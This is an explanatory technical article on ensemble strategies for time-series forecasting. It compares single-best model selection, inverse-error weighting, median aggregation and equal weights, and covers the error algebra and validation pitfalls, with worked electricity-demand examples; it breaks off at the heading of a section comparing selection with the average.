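# Ensemble Strategies for Time-Series Forecasting: Single-Best Selection, Performance-Weighted Averaging and Robust Aggregation

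## Several forecasts, one answer: the three strategies

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as hourly electricity demand or quarterly economic output, and time-series forecasting estimates its future values from its past ones. Forecasters often have several suitable models. They can use only one, or they can merge all the forecasts into one. Statisticians call this merging forecast combination, while machine-learning researchers usually call it an ensemble. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than fifty years of this work in *Forecast combinations*. They searched the Web of Science database and found that 13.8% of the forecasting papers from 2021 concerned combination in some form.

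Suppose a utility needs to forecast tomorrow's demand at noon, and its analysts have fitted three models to the same history. ARIMA predicts a series from its own recent values and recent errors, exponential smoothing averages past observations, giving less weight to older ones, and Prophet fits a trend plus repeating seasonal curves. The forecasting system in *TimeSeriesScientist* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is directed by a language model, chose these same three models for a stretch of electricity-consumption data. In our invented example, ARIMA forecasts 100 megawatts, exponential smoothing 104 and Prophet 126, and their average errors over recent weeks were 4, 5 and 10 megawatts.

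The utility has to issue one number. Single-best selection uses only the model with the best record and gives 100. Performance-weighted averaging, here with weights proportional to one over each model's past error, gives about 106. Robust aggregation, here the median, gives 104. The simple average, which weights every model equally and serves as the benchmark for the other rules, gives 110. The models and data are the same throughout, so the spread from 100 to 110 comes from the choice of rule.

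### Models, data and horizons

The individual models are called base models, and the set available for a task is the pool. Pools can be very mixed. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) uses a pool of eleven. Some of its members, such as exponential smoothing and a "seasonal naive" rule that repeats the value from one season ago, learn from each series separately. The neural networks and tree-based models learn from all the series in a dataset at once. Another member, Chronos-Bolt, is a foundation model, pretrained on a large body of other series, that forecasts new ones without further training. These differences can be ignored when combining the models, because the combination rule uses only their forecasts.

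This also separates forecast combination from bagging and boosting, two machine-learning methods that are also called ensembles. Bagging trains the same kind of model many times on random resamples of the data and averages the fits. Boosting adds small models in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by its predecessors. Both methods produce a single model built from many fits, which can enter a pool like any other. Two of the eleven base models of Bosch and colleagues are boosted trees. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2025) built its pools by redrawing the random parameters of one type of neural network, which is much like bagging, but then weighted the resulting networks by their past errors, which is forecast combination in the sense used here.

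The forecast origin is the last observation available when a forecast is made, and the horizon is the number of future steps to be forecast. Analysts divide the history before the origin into training data, from which the base models learn, and validation data, which they hold out to score the models. A model's validation score is its average error on the validation data. Analysts may use a final stretch, the test data, only to measure how well the finished procedure works, not to choose a model or set a weight. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) distinguishes fixed-origin evaluation, which uses one origin and one stretch of held-out data, from rolling-origin evaluation, in which the origin moves forward through the series and each model makes a new forecast at each origin, using only the data available at that date. Scores from a single origin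 may reflect a pattern peculiar to that stretch of held-out data.

Holding out validation data leaves less for training, which is a serious loss when the series is short. In one example from *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* (2026), three models forecast a measure of voltage imbalance on an electricity grid 52 weeks ahead, from 105 weeks of history. A validation window as long as the horizon would leave 53 weeks for training, barely more than one yearly cycle. This puts rules that need validation scores at a disadvantage.

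### Measuring the error

A point forecast is one number per future step. The simplest score for it is the mean absolute error, or MAE, the average distance between forecast and outcome over the H steps of the horizon:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_h-\hat y_h\right|$$

Here $y_h$ is the outcome at step h and $\hat y_h$ is the forecast. The MAE is in the units of the series. An MAE of 10 is probably good for a series that averages 1,000 and very bad for one that averages 1, so averaging the MAE across series with different units or scales is not meaningful.

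The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the outcome before averaging, which removes the units but causes other problems. A miss of 10 megawatts counts as 5% when demand is 200 and as 20% when demand is 50, so MAPE penalises an error in the troughs of a seasonal series far more than an equal error at the peaks. When an outcome is zero, the percentage is infinite or undefined. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, gave two ordinary series that contain exact zeros, the monthly stock returns of the Walt Disney Corporation and the sales of a lubricant in large containers.

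Their own proposal was the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides the MAE by the average error that a naive forecast, "the next value will equal the last one", makes on the training data:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-1}\right|}$$

where T is the number of training observations. A MASE of 2 means that the forecast errors are about twice as large as the one-step errors of the naive forecast in training. Since the divisor is the same for every model of a given series, the MASE ranks the models exactly as the MAE does, and its advantage lies in averaging over many series. It has a weak spot of its own: as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, a divisor computed on the training data may be badly out of scale once the series has jumped to a new level.

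Which model ranks first can depend on the score. Suppose one model misses by 3 on each of four days, and another is exactly right on three days and misses by 10 on the fourth. The second has the lower MAE (2.5 against 3), but the first has the lower mean squared error (9 against 25). Selection would therefore keep the second model under MAE and the first under mean squared error, and performance weighting would give the larger weight to that same model.

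Many users want a range as well as a number. A quantile forecast at level 0.9 is a value that the outcome should fall below nine times in ten. Its score is the quantile loss, which for a forecast q at level τ is

$$L_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

If the 0.9 quantile forecast for noon is 120 megawatts and demand turns out to be 130, the loss is 9; if demand is 110, the loss is 1. This lopsided penalty pushes a forecaster towards a value that demand will seldom exceed. The average quantile loss over many levels approximates half the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard score for whole distributions. Bosch and colleagues used nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. A rule for combining point forecasts can be extended to quantiles by applying it separately at each level.

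### One notation for all the rules

Let there be k base models. Write $\hat y_{i,h}$ for the forecast of model i at step h, and $s_i$ for its validation score, where lower is better. Every rule is then a function of the k forecasts, and all the rules considered so far are weighted averages:

$$\hat y_h=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\hat y_{i,h},\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i=1$$

They differ in where the weights come from.

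| Rule | Weights | Utility's answer (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-best selection | 1 for the model with the lowest $s_i$, 0 for the others | 100 |
| Performance-weighted averaging | larger for lower $s_i$, for example $w_i=(1/s_i)/\sum_j(1/s_j)$ | 106.2 |
| Robust aggregation (median) | 1 for the middle forecast at each step, 0 for the others | 104 |
| Equal weights | 1/k for every model | 110 |

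To compute the median, one sorts the k forecasts at each step and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if k is even. A trimmed mean is a milder version that drops the same number of forecasts from the top and bottom of the sorted list and averages the rest. Ballarin and colleagues write the median as a set of weights, which shows how it differs from selection. Selection uses the same model for the whole horizon, whereas the median may take the noon value from ARIMA and the evening value from Prophet, because the order of the forecasts changes from step to step.

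When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the combined forecast always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in the pool. If demand at noon turns out to be 95, all four answers in the table are too high, and no other weights of this kind could have brought the forecast down to 95. Some methods, such as stacking, avoid this limit. Stacking trains a second model on held-out forecasts to learn how to combine the base models. The second model may use negative weights, add a constant or be nonlinear, but this gives it more to estimate.

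### Past errors, present disagreement, or neither

Selection and performance weighting use past errors but not the spread of the current forecasts, whereas robust aggregation does the reverse. If a fault makes Prophet forecast 500 megawatts instead of 126, its weight under the inverse-error rule is still about 0.18, so the weighted average rises from 106 to 174. The equal-weight average rises to 235. The median stays at 104, and selection stays at 100 only because the fault did not occur in the chosen model. If the forecasts are instead left unchanged and the past errors of ARIMA and Prophet are swapped, selection rises from 100 to 126 and the weighted average from 106 to 113, while the median and the equal-weight average do not change.

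A forecaster who selects a single model assumes that the one with the best validation score will also be best, or close to it, over the coming horizon. Performance weighting requires only that the better models of the past remain somewhat better. A forecaster who takes the median assumes that the middle of the current forecasts is roughly right and that a forecast far from the others is probably a mistake. This assumption fails when the outlying forecast differs for a good reason, for example because it comes from the only model with access to a weather forecast on the eve of a heatwave. Equal weights require no estimates, but they are a poor choice if some models in the pool are plainly bad. A forecaster who uses them is in effect judging that the models are of similar quality, or that there are too few data to tell them apart.

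How well a model's past accuracy predicts its future accuracy depends on the series. A collection of series is heterogeneous if its members differ in frequency, length, seasonality, noise or subject. The benchmarks of Zhao and colleagues are a small example, with 69,680 electricity-transformer readings taken every 15 minutes, daily exchange rates and 966 weekly figures on influenza-like illness. A model that is best on average over such a collection can easily be the wrong choice for one of its series.

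Concept drift is change over time in the relation between past data and future values. As households in a region install solar panels, midday demand from the grid falls slightly every year, and a model that was best three years ago gradually loses its lead. Recent validation data already contain part of the change, which gives the forecaster some chance to react. A regime change is abrupt and lasting, as when a lockdown closes offices and factories within a week and changes the daily pattern of demand. Econometricians call this a structural break, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that the term overlaps considerably with what machine-learning researchers call sudden concept drift. If the break lies in the future and nothing like it appears in the history, no way of dividing the data will reveal it, and even rolling-origin evaluation will greatly understate future error.

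### From an ox to the forecasting competitions

Combining estimates is older than forecasting as a discipline. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traces the idea to Laplace, who in the 1810s derived a formula for merging two estimates of the same quantity but judged it unusable because nobody knew the error distribution it required. The best-known early case is a weight-judging competition at a cattle show in the west of England. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, examined 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox and reported a median of 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. He preferred the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of the voters would condemn any other figure as too high or too low. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found small errors in both numbers. The median was 1,208 and the ox weighed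 1,197, exactly the mean of the guesses, so trimming the extremes would have made the answer worse. One competition can't show whether the mean or the median is better in general. Galton also had no record of the competitors' earlier guesses, so he could not have selected or weighted them by past accuracy.

Bates and Granger (1969) introduced weights based on past errors to the forecasting literature in *The Combination of Forecasts*. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either. They argued against the habit of keeping only the better forecast, because the discarded one nearly always contains some useful independent information. Either it uses variables that the other omits, or it assumes a different form for the relationship between the variables. They conceded that in the second case a combination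 need not beat the better forecast.

When Newbold and Granger presented a larger comparison in 1974, several discussants objected that if averaging an ARIMA model with something else improves it, the ARIMA model was wrong and the analyst should find the right one. Clemen describes this as a clash with the statistical outlook of the time, in which the analyst's task was to identify the process behind the data. Combining forecasts accepts that the analyst may be unable to do this. The debate then moved to large empirical contests, beginning with the M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis organised and reported in 1982. It used 1,001 economic series, and the simple average did better than the other combination method tested.

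## Why averaging reduces error, and when one model is better

Averaging works because the errors of different models partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on the models' relative accuracy and on how correlated their errors are. We assume for now that the forecaster knows both exactly, although in practice they have to be estimated, which adds error.

### What cancels and what remains

A model's error is the outcome minus its forecast. A model is unbiased if its errors average zero over many forecasts. An unbiased model's error variance equals its mean squared error, whose square root is the root mean squared error (RMSE). The correlation r between two models' errors is 1 if they always miss in the same direction and in fixed proportion, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if they tend to miss in opposite directions.

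Take m unbiased models, each with error variance s² (a true variance here, not a validation score), and let every pair of errors have correlation r. The error of the simple average is the average of the m errors, since the outcome is the same for all of them. Squaring that average produces m² products. In m of them a model's error multiplies itself, with expected value s². In the other m(m−1) it multiplies another model's error, with expected value rs². Therefore

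$$\text{MSE}_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m s^2+m(m-1)\,r s^2\right]=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as the pool grows, so the squared error can't fall below rs². At r = 0.9, averaging can remove at most 10% of a single model's squared error, or about 5% of its RMSE, however many models are used. For any value of r, averaging two models gives half of the possible reduction in squared error, five give 80% and ten give 90%.

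Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace the algebra of disagreement between models back to the 1990s. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, gives the version most useful to forecasters, which drops the assumption that all models are alike. In this version, the squared error of the average forecast is 1/m times the mean error variance plus (m−1)/m times the mean covariance, where m is the number of models and the covariance of two errors is their correlation times the product of their RMSEs. With ten models, the mean covariance already has a weight of 90%.

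Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, argued that the average's squared error falls as models are added, so a single model is unlikely to beat the average in a large pool. Käso, responding to a 2018 version of the argument, objected that errors are nearly always positively correlated. The average's squared error then approaches the mean covariance of the errors instead of zero, and this limit may be higher than the squared error of the best model. Käso's algebra is correct, so adding models does not guarantee that the average will beat the best one.

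Some of the correlation comes from shocks to the outcome that nobody could have foreseen. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, split each forecaster's error into this common shock and the forecaster's own noise. If the shock makes up nine tenths of every model's squared error, r is 0.9 even when the models have nothing else in common, and no forecasting method could get below the floor. If the models also share data and assumptions, the floor is higher than it has to be, and a model built differently could lower it.

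### The best weights when the errors are known

Equal weights are the natural choice for equally good models. For models of different quality, Bates and Granger worked out the weights that minimise squared error. (Clemen credits Reid, who published in 1968 and 1969, with developing such a model at about the same time.) Let two unbiased models have RMSEs σ₁ and σ₂, and give the first a weight of w and the second 1 − w. The combined error has variance

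$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\,r\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero and solving gives

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

When errors are uncorrelated, each model's weight is inversely proportional to its mean squared error. Correlation shifts weight towards the more accurate model. Suppose the utility's ARIMA model has an RMSE of 4 megawatts and its exponential smoothing model has an RMSE of 5. (*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) recounts that Bates and Granger's airline forecasts came from the same two methods.) ARIMA alone has a mean squared error of 16.

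| Error correlation r | Optimal weight, ARIMA | Optimal weight, exponential smoothing | MSE, optimal weights | MSE, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 9.76 | 10.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 14.29 | 15.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 16.00 | 18.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | −0.40 | 15.20 | 19.25 |

At r = 0.8, combining exponential smoothing with the stronger model does not reduce the error, whatever weight it gets. The correlation then equals the ratio of the two RMSEs, 4/5, as happens when the weaker model's error is the stronger model's error plus unrelated noise. Chan and Pauwels assume that every model's error is the best model's error plus an independent deviation, and they prove that no combination of the other models can then beat the best one.

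Above that correlation, the weaker model's weight turns negative. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain why this can be sensible. When the errors are this highly correlated, both models usually miss on the same side, and the weaker one misses by more. If ARIMA forecasts 100 and exponential smoothing 104, both are probably too high and the true value is probably below 100. Weights of 1.4 and −0.4 give 98.4. If the errors are perfectly correlated and exponential smoothing misses by 5 whenever ARIMA misses by 4, weights of 5 and −4 remove the error completely.

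These weights are very sensitive to r, though. If the correlation were 0.85 instead of 0.95, ARIMA's optimal weight would fall from 2.00 to 1.14. This sensitivity is why Radchenko and colleagues call this region unstable and why forecasters often set negative weights to zero.

For any number of models, collect the error variances and covariances in a matrix Σ, with the variances on the diagonal, and let **1** be a column of ones. The optimal weights and the squared error they achieve are

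$$\mathbf{w}^*=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}},\qquad \text{MSE}^*=\frac{1}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

Wang and colleagues note that this squared error is never larger than that of the best single model. The minimisation includes the option of putting all the weight on one model, so selecting a single model can at best equal this error.

Equal weights are optimal whenever every row of the error covariance matrix Σ has the same sum. Each row sum is proportional to the covariance between one model's error and the error of the simple average. If this covariance is the same for all models, moving a little weight from one model to another does not reduce the variance of the combined error. Equal variances and equal correlations together meet the condition, but so do many less regular patterns.

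Elliott and Liao also asked how much optimal weights improve on equal weights when the condition fails. They examined forecasts of US economic output from the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Even after they removed an estimate of the common shock, every pair of forecasters had positively correlated errors, mostly strongly so, and the error variances were similar. They then drew random correlation matrices, assuming equal variances and allowing no negative correlations or negative optimal weights. In the vast majority of draws, the squared error with equal weights was less than 5% higher than with optimal weights.

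The worst case considered for equal weights is a pool with many near-copies of one forecast. In one example, two of eight forecasters have independent noise and the other six make almost the same forecast. Averaging all eight gives a squared error about 16% higher than the optimal rule, which averages the two and ignores the six. Someone who combines six variants of one neural network with two unrelated models runs the same risk.

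A large common shock makes the choice of weights even less important. Suppose two models have independent noise with variances 1 and 4. The optimal weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and equal weights have 56% more squared error. If a shock with variance 20 also affects both models, the optimal weights stay the same, but equal weights have only about 2% more squared error. *Forecast combination when outcomes are difficult to predict* shows that, in general, when the common shock is large, the best weights can be far from equal and still barely improve on equal weights.

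### When equal weights beat the better of two models

Equal weights can do worse than the optimum and still beat selection. For two models, the squared error of the simple average is V(½), so it beats the stronger model when

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}<\sigma_1^2$$

Let q = σ₂/σ₁ be the ratio of the weaker model's RMSE to the stronger model's. Dividing by σ₁² and rearranging gives q² + 2rq − 3 < 0, which for positive q means

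$$q<-r+\sqrt{r^2+3}$$

| Error correlation r | Equal weights win if the RMSE ratio is below | Largest possible cut in squared error (equally good models) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 1.17 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 5% |

When two models' errors are independent, their equal-weight average is more accurate than the better model even if the other model's RMSE is 70% higher. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average is less accurate than the better model if the other's RMSE is only 6% higher. At that correlation, averaging two equally good models reduces mean squared error by 5%, but averaging a model with one whose RMSE is 20% higher gives a mean squared error 15% above the better model's.

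Many modern pools resemble the bottom row. Their models are trained on overlapping data, often with similar architectures, and fail to predict the same unexpected changes. Averaging them reduces error a little if they are about equally accurate, but increases it relative to the best model if that model is clearly more accurate than the rest. Averaging the best model with one of a different kind can still reduce error when the second model is almost 30% worse, if their errors correlate at only 0.5.

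For current foundation models, the choice between averaging two models and using the better one can be close. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports the MASE of several such models in eight test categories. Between TimesFM 3.0 and Chronos-2, the ratio of the worse score to the better ranges from 1.01 to 1.15 and exceeds 1.05 in six categories. MASE ratios are only a rough substitute for RMSE ratios, but on that basis equal weights would lose to the better model in those six categories if the error correlation r were 0.9, and win in all eight if it were 0.7. The case for averaging is weaker with Moirai 2, whose MASE is 20% to 64% above that of TimesFM 3.0. An equal-weight average of the two would beat TimesFM 3.0 only if r were below about 0.65 in the category where their scores are closest, and below 0.1 in the one where they are furthest apart.

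Käso gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for large pools with no negative correlations. The average beats every member if the mean correlation is below the ratio of the lowest error variance to the highest. When the worst RMSE is 1.2 times the best, that limit is 0.69. The average beats the best model in many published cases, which Käso attributes to the fact that the models tend to be similarly accurate, pushing the limit close to 1.

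### Accuracy minus spread

Variances and correlations describe errors over many forecasts. A related identity, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994, holds for every single forecast. Write $\bar y$ for the simple average of the m forecasts and y for the outcome:

$$(\bar y-y)^2=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\hat y_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\hat y_i-\bar y)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the squared error of the individual forecasts, averaged over the models, minus their mean squared distance from the average forecast. This follows from writing each error as $(\hat y_i-\bar y)+(\bar y-y)$, squaring it and averaging over the models. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

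The utility's three forecasts for noon were 100, 104 and 126, with an average of 110 and a spread of about 131. If demand turns out to be 108, the members' mean squared error is about 135, while the average's squared error is 4, lower than that of any member. If demand is 95, the spread is still 131, but the members' mean squared error rises to 356 and the average's squared error to 225, compared with 25 for ARIMA alone. The identity guarantees only that the average's squared error is no higher than the members' mean squared error, so the best member can still beat the average.

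Wood and colleagues warn that people often wrongly cite this result as the reason all ensembles work. It holds only for squared error and the arithmetic mean. The guarantee is weaker for absolute error, and so for MAE and MASE. The average's error is never larger than the members' mean error, but it is smaller only if the forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome. If demand is 95, for example, all three forecasts are too high, by 5, 9 and 31, so their mean error and the error of their average are both 15.

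Although the spread is subtracted, increasing it makes the average less accurate if the members' mean squared error rises by more. Suppose the utility adds a fourth model that forecasts 150 when demand is 108. This forecast is far from the others because it is inaccurate, so it raises the spread from 131 to 398 but also raises the members' mean squared error from 135 to 542. The squared error of the average therefore rises from 4 to 144.

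A model can be too inaccurate to include even if its errors are independent of the others'. If all the models' errors are independent, adding one model to m equally good ones lowers the squared error of the equal-weight average only if the new model's squared error is less than 2 + 1/m times that of each existing model. With ten existing models, the limit is 2.1 times. Positive correlation between errors usually lowers this limit.

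Wood and colleagues extend the analysis to repeated training on different samples. Apart from irreducible noise, the ensemble's expected error is the models' average bias plus their average variance, minus their diversity. Variance here means how much a model's forecast would change with a different training sample. Making every model more erratic increases both diversity and variance, so Wood and colleagues treat diversity as something to trade off rather than maximise.

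Adding a different type of forecast does not always improve accuracy. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, used surveys and time-series models to forecast 14 US economic variables at four horizons. They expected combining the two to help, since time-series models often produce closely correlated forecasts and survey respondents can take account of announced policy changes. The average of the survey forecasts beat every time-series model in 36 of the 56 cases. Combining this average with the models' forecasts mostly improved on the models alone, but did not systematically improve on the survey average alone.

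### Errors that every model shares

All the variance formulas above assume unbiased models. The mean error of the simple average is the mean of the models' mean errors, so biases in opposite directions offset each other. For example, a model that is 5 megawatts too high on average cancels one that is 5 megawatts too low. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the models share. If every model was trained before a large factory closed and now forecasts 10 megawatts too much, their average is also 10 megawatts too high.

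Unequal weights do not help. With weights that sum to one, the combination contains the shared bias exactly once, however the forecaster divides them:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i(\hat y_i+b)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\hat y_i+b$$

Negative weights can correct errors that differ in size from model to model, but they can't remove a constant error that all the models share. Medians and trimmed means also shift by b when every forecast does. To remove the 10 megawatts, the utility has to subtract an estimate of the bias, retrain the models on data from after the closure, or add a model that accounts for the closure.

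## Scoring models on past data and keeping the best one

The optimal weights and break-even ratios above depend on the models' true errors, which forecasters must estimate from past data. Single-best selection relies entirely on these estimates.

### From history to a score

The simplest procedure is a single holdout. Suppose the utility has 365 days of demand data and needs forecasts for the next seven. Its analysts set aside days 359 to 365, fit each model to days 1 to 358, forecast the held-out week and compute each model's mean absolute error. They then refit the model with the lowest error to all 365 days and use it to forecast the coming week. The choice depends on one week, which may have included a holiday or a storm.

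Rolling-origin evaluation repeats this at several dates. In the version that Bosch and colleagues use, the analysts choose a number of windows K, each as long as the horizon H. They remove the last K windows from the history, train the models on what remains and forecast the first removed window. They then move the origin forward by H steps and repeat until they have forecasts for all K windows. With four windows of seven days, the utility's origins are days 337, 344, 351 and 358. If $L_{i,k}$ is the loss of model i in window k, its validation score is

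$$s_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_{i,k}$$

The training window can expand or stay a fixed length. With an expanding window, the last fit uses days 1 to 358. With a fixed window of 180 days, it uses days 179 to 358. Expanding windows give the models more data, while fixed windows discard old data that may no longer resemble the present. The analysts should train the final model with the same kind of window they used for scoring, or the score will be for a different model from the one they use.

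Using more windows makes the score less dependent on any one week, but it leaves little training data for the earliest windows. With forty weekly windows, the utility's first forecast origin would be day 85. A neural network trained on 85 days may forecast poorly and still be the best model when trained on 365.

The horizon and metric should match how the forecast will be used. One-day-ahead errors are a poor guide if the utility plans a week ahead. A mismatched metric can also favor a useless model. *TW3Cast* (Thierry and Rochet, 2026) describes a system that chooses among foundation models and fine-tuned versions of them. Thierry and Rochet found that a model could win on MASE while giving the same value for all nine quantiles, which gives no information about uncertainty. Their system therefore scores candidates on both MASE and an approximation of the CRPS.

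### The chance of choosing the wrong model

A validation score is the model's true error plus noise from the particular windows used. Suppose one of two models is better by D, and the estimated difference between them has standard error S. If the noise is roughly normal, the worse model gets the better score with probability

$$P(\text{wrong choice})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{S}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. When D is half of S, the probability is 31%. When D equals S it is 16%, and when D is twice S it is 2%.

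If the true mean absolute error is 4 megawatts for ARIMA and 5 for exponential smoothing, D is 1. Assume the difference between their weekly scores has a standard deviation of 2. With one validation week, S is 2 and the chance of choosing exponential smoothing, the worse model, is 31%. If the weeks are independent, S falls with the square root of their number, so the chance drops to 16% with four weeks and 2% with sixteen.

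Noise affects the choice between two models only if it changes the difference between their errors. A storm that adds 3 megawatts to both models' errors leaves their ranking unchanged. This is a good reason to score every model on the same windows, since otherwise one model may win because its weeks were easier to forecast.

A wrong choice adds a loss of D, so the average loss from selection is D times the probability of a wrong choice. For a given S, this average is largest when D is about three quarters of S, where it is only 0.17S. Mistakes are common when the models are nearly equal, but they add little loss then, and they become rare as D grows.

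Chan and Pauwels warn that comparing mean squared errors without a statistical test can mislead. But a forecaster whose test finds no significant difference still has to issue a forecast, and equal weights are a natural fallback. Thierry and Rochet do something similar. Their system uses a blend of the two largest architectures in their pool when that blend scores within 5% of the winner, because they think a narrow win is usually noise.

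### Why the winner's score is too low

The model with the lowest score is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Suppose k models all have a true error of μ, and their validation scores have noise with standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ between models. The expected score of the winner is

$$E\left[\min_i s_i\right]=\mu-c_k\,s\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal variables. It rises with k because more candidates mean more chances of an unusually lucky score. The table assumes a true error of 5 megawatts, s = 0.5 and independent noise.

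| Equally good candidates | $c_k$ | Winner's expected validation score (MW) | True error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.72 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.23 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.88 | 5 |

A forecaster who picks the best of 50 would expect an error of 3.88 but get one of 5. This gap shrinks when the models' scores are positively correlated, because luck that all the models share doesn't affect which one wins. It also shrinks when one model has a clear lead. With two models, the winner's score is too low on average by S times the standard normal density at D/S, where D is the lead and S is its standard error. That is 0.40S for a tie and 0.05S for a lead of two standard errors.

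When all the candidates are equally good, the optimism makes the forecaster overestimate future accuracy but does not make the choice worse. The choice gets worse when there are many weaker candidates and one better one. If the better model has a true error of 4.5 and the others have true errors of 5, again with independent noise of 0.5, the better model is chosen 76% of the time when there is one other candidate and about 13% of the time when there are 49.

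The optimism also biases comparisons with the equal-weight average in favor of selection if the forecaster makes them on the validation windows instead of the test data. The selected model has the lowest of k scores on those windows, whereas the average is a single rule fixed in advance.

### How validation goes wrong

Overlapping windows make the evidence look stronger than it is. In *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) moved the origin forward one month at a time and forecast 18 months from each origin, so neighbouring windows shared 17 months. By their first selection date, at month 90, they had 25 complete 18-month forecasts for each method, but only two non-overlapping windows could fit in the 42 months of outcomes. The extra origins still help a little, but it would be a mistake to compute S as if all 25 were independent.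 If the monthly differences between two models are independent, the usual formula understates S by a factor of about √H in a long record. For an 18-month horizon that factor is 4.2, so a lead that appears to be two standard errors is actually about half of one.

Analysts can also give one model an advantage by tuning it on the windows they use for selection. Suppose they try 20 settings of a neural network, all with a true error of 5.5, and compare the best-scoring one with exponential smoothing, whose true error is 5. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the network's expected score is 4.57, so they will usually select it. To avoid this, they can tune on earlier windows and select on later ones.

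The same problem can affect the rule for selecting models. Thierry and Rochet tested different versions of their tie-breaks and thresholds by having each version choose models on older windows, then scoring those choices on recent ones. They report that adding a candidate never makes their system worse on its selection criterion. This is true by construction, because a candidate enters only if it scores better on past windows. Some candidates will do so by luck. Their official test results are better evidence. In 69 of 70 benchmark settings, the specialised model or blend they had chosen beat their general selection procedure, with a median gain of 2.0% in MASE.

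Users cannot ensure, by how they split their own data, that a foundation model was not pretrained on the validation windows. If the pretraining data included the utility's demand series, the model's validation score partly measures memorization, and the model will lose that advantage on new data. The safest remedy is to validate only on data recorded after the model's training ended, but this may leave few windows. Thierry and Rochet accept a model that they fine-tuned on the same series only if its score is at least 12% better than that of the best general model. This margin is crude because it lets through a model whose unfair advantage is larger than 12% and may exclude a good model whose advantage is small.

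### How often selection finds the best model

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested how often ten validation procedures pick the best model. They used 3,111 series, most of them daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, and 50 models made from different settings of eleven machine-learning algorithms. They applied each procedure to the first 70% of a series to choose a model, then compared the models' one-step forecasts on the last 30% to find the best one. The procedures picked the best model 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for random choice.

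The loss in accuracy was nevertheless typically small, with the median RMSE of the chosen model between 0.28% and 0.58% above that of the best model in the pool. Many of the 50 models were variants of the same algorithm, so choosing a near-best model added little error. These medians conceal the large errors that every procedure made on some series. On the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the median loss was 1.19% with the best procedure and 2.25% with a single holdout, the worst procedure overall. Cerqueira and colleagues measured losses against the best model in hindsight, so their results do not show whether equal weights would have done better than selection.

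Except for the single holdout, the choice of procedure made little difference. Growing the training set block by block gave a median loss of 0.28%, while a sliding window gave 0.34%. This sliding window contained only a tenth of the data, so the comparison is weak evidence about fixed windows in general. Ranking the models in each window and averaging the ranks, which limits the effect of one very bad window, worked about as well as averaging the errors.

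Ordinary cross-validation did surprisingly well, with a median loss of 0.32%, close to the best. It shuffles the observations into groups and tests on each group in turn, so models may train on data from after the period they forecast. In an earlier test on 174 series, summarised by Cerqueira and colleagues, it was the worst procedure for estimating the size of a model's error. For that purpose, they recommend cross-validation with unshuffled blocks if the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stay the same over time, and holdouts at several randomly chosen dates if it is not. A procedure can underestimate every model's error and still rank the models well if the bias is similar for all of them.

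### Selection against the average

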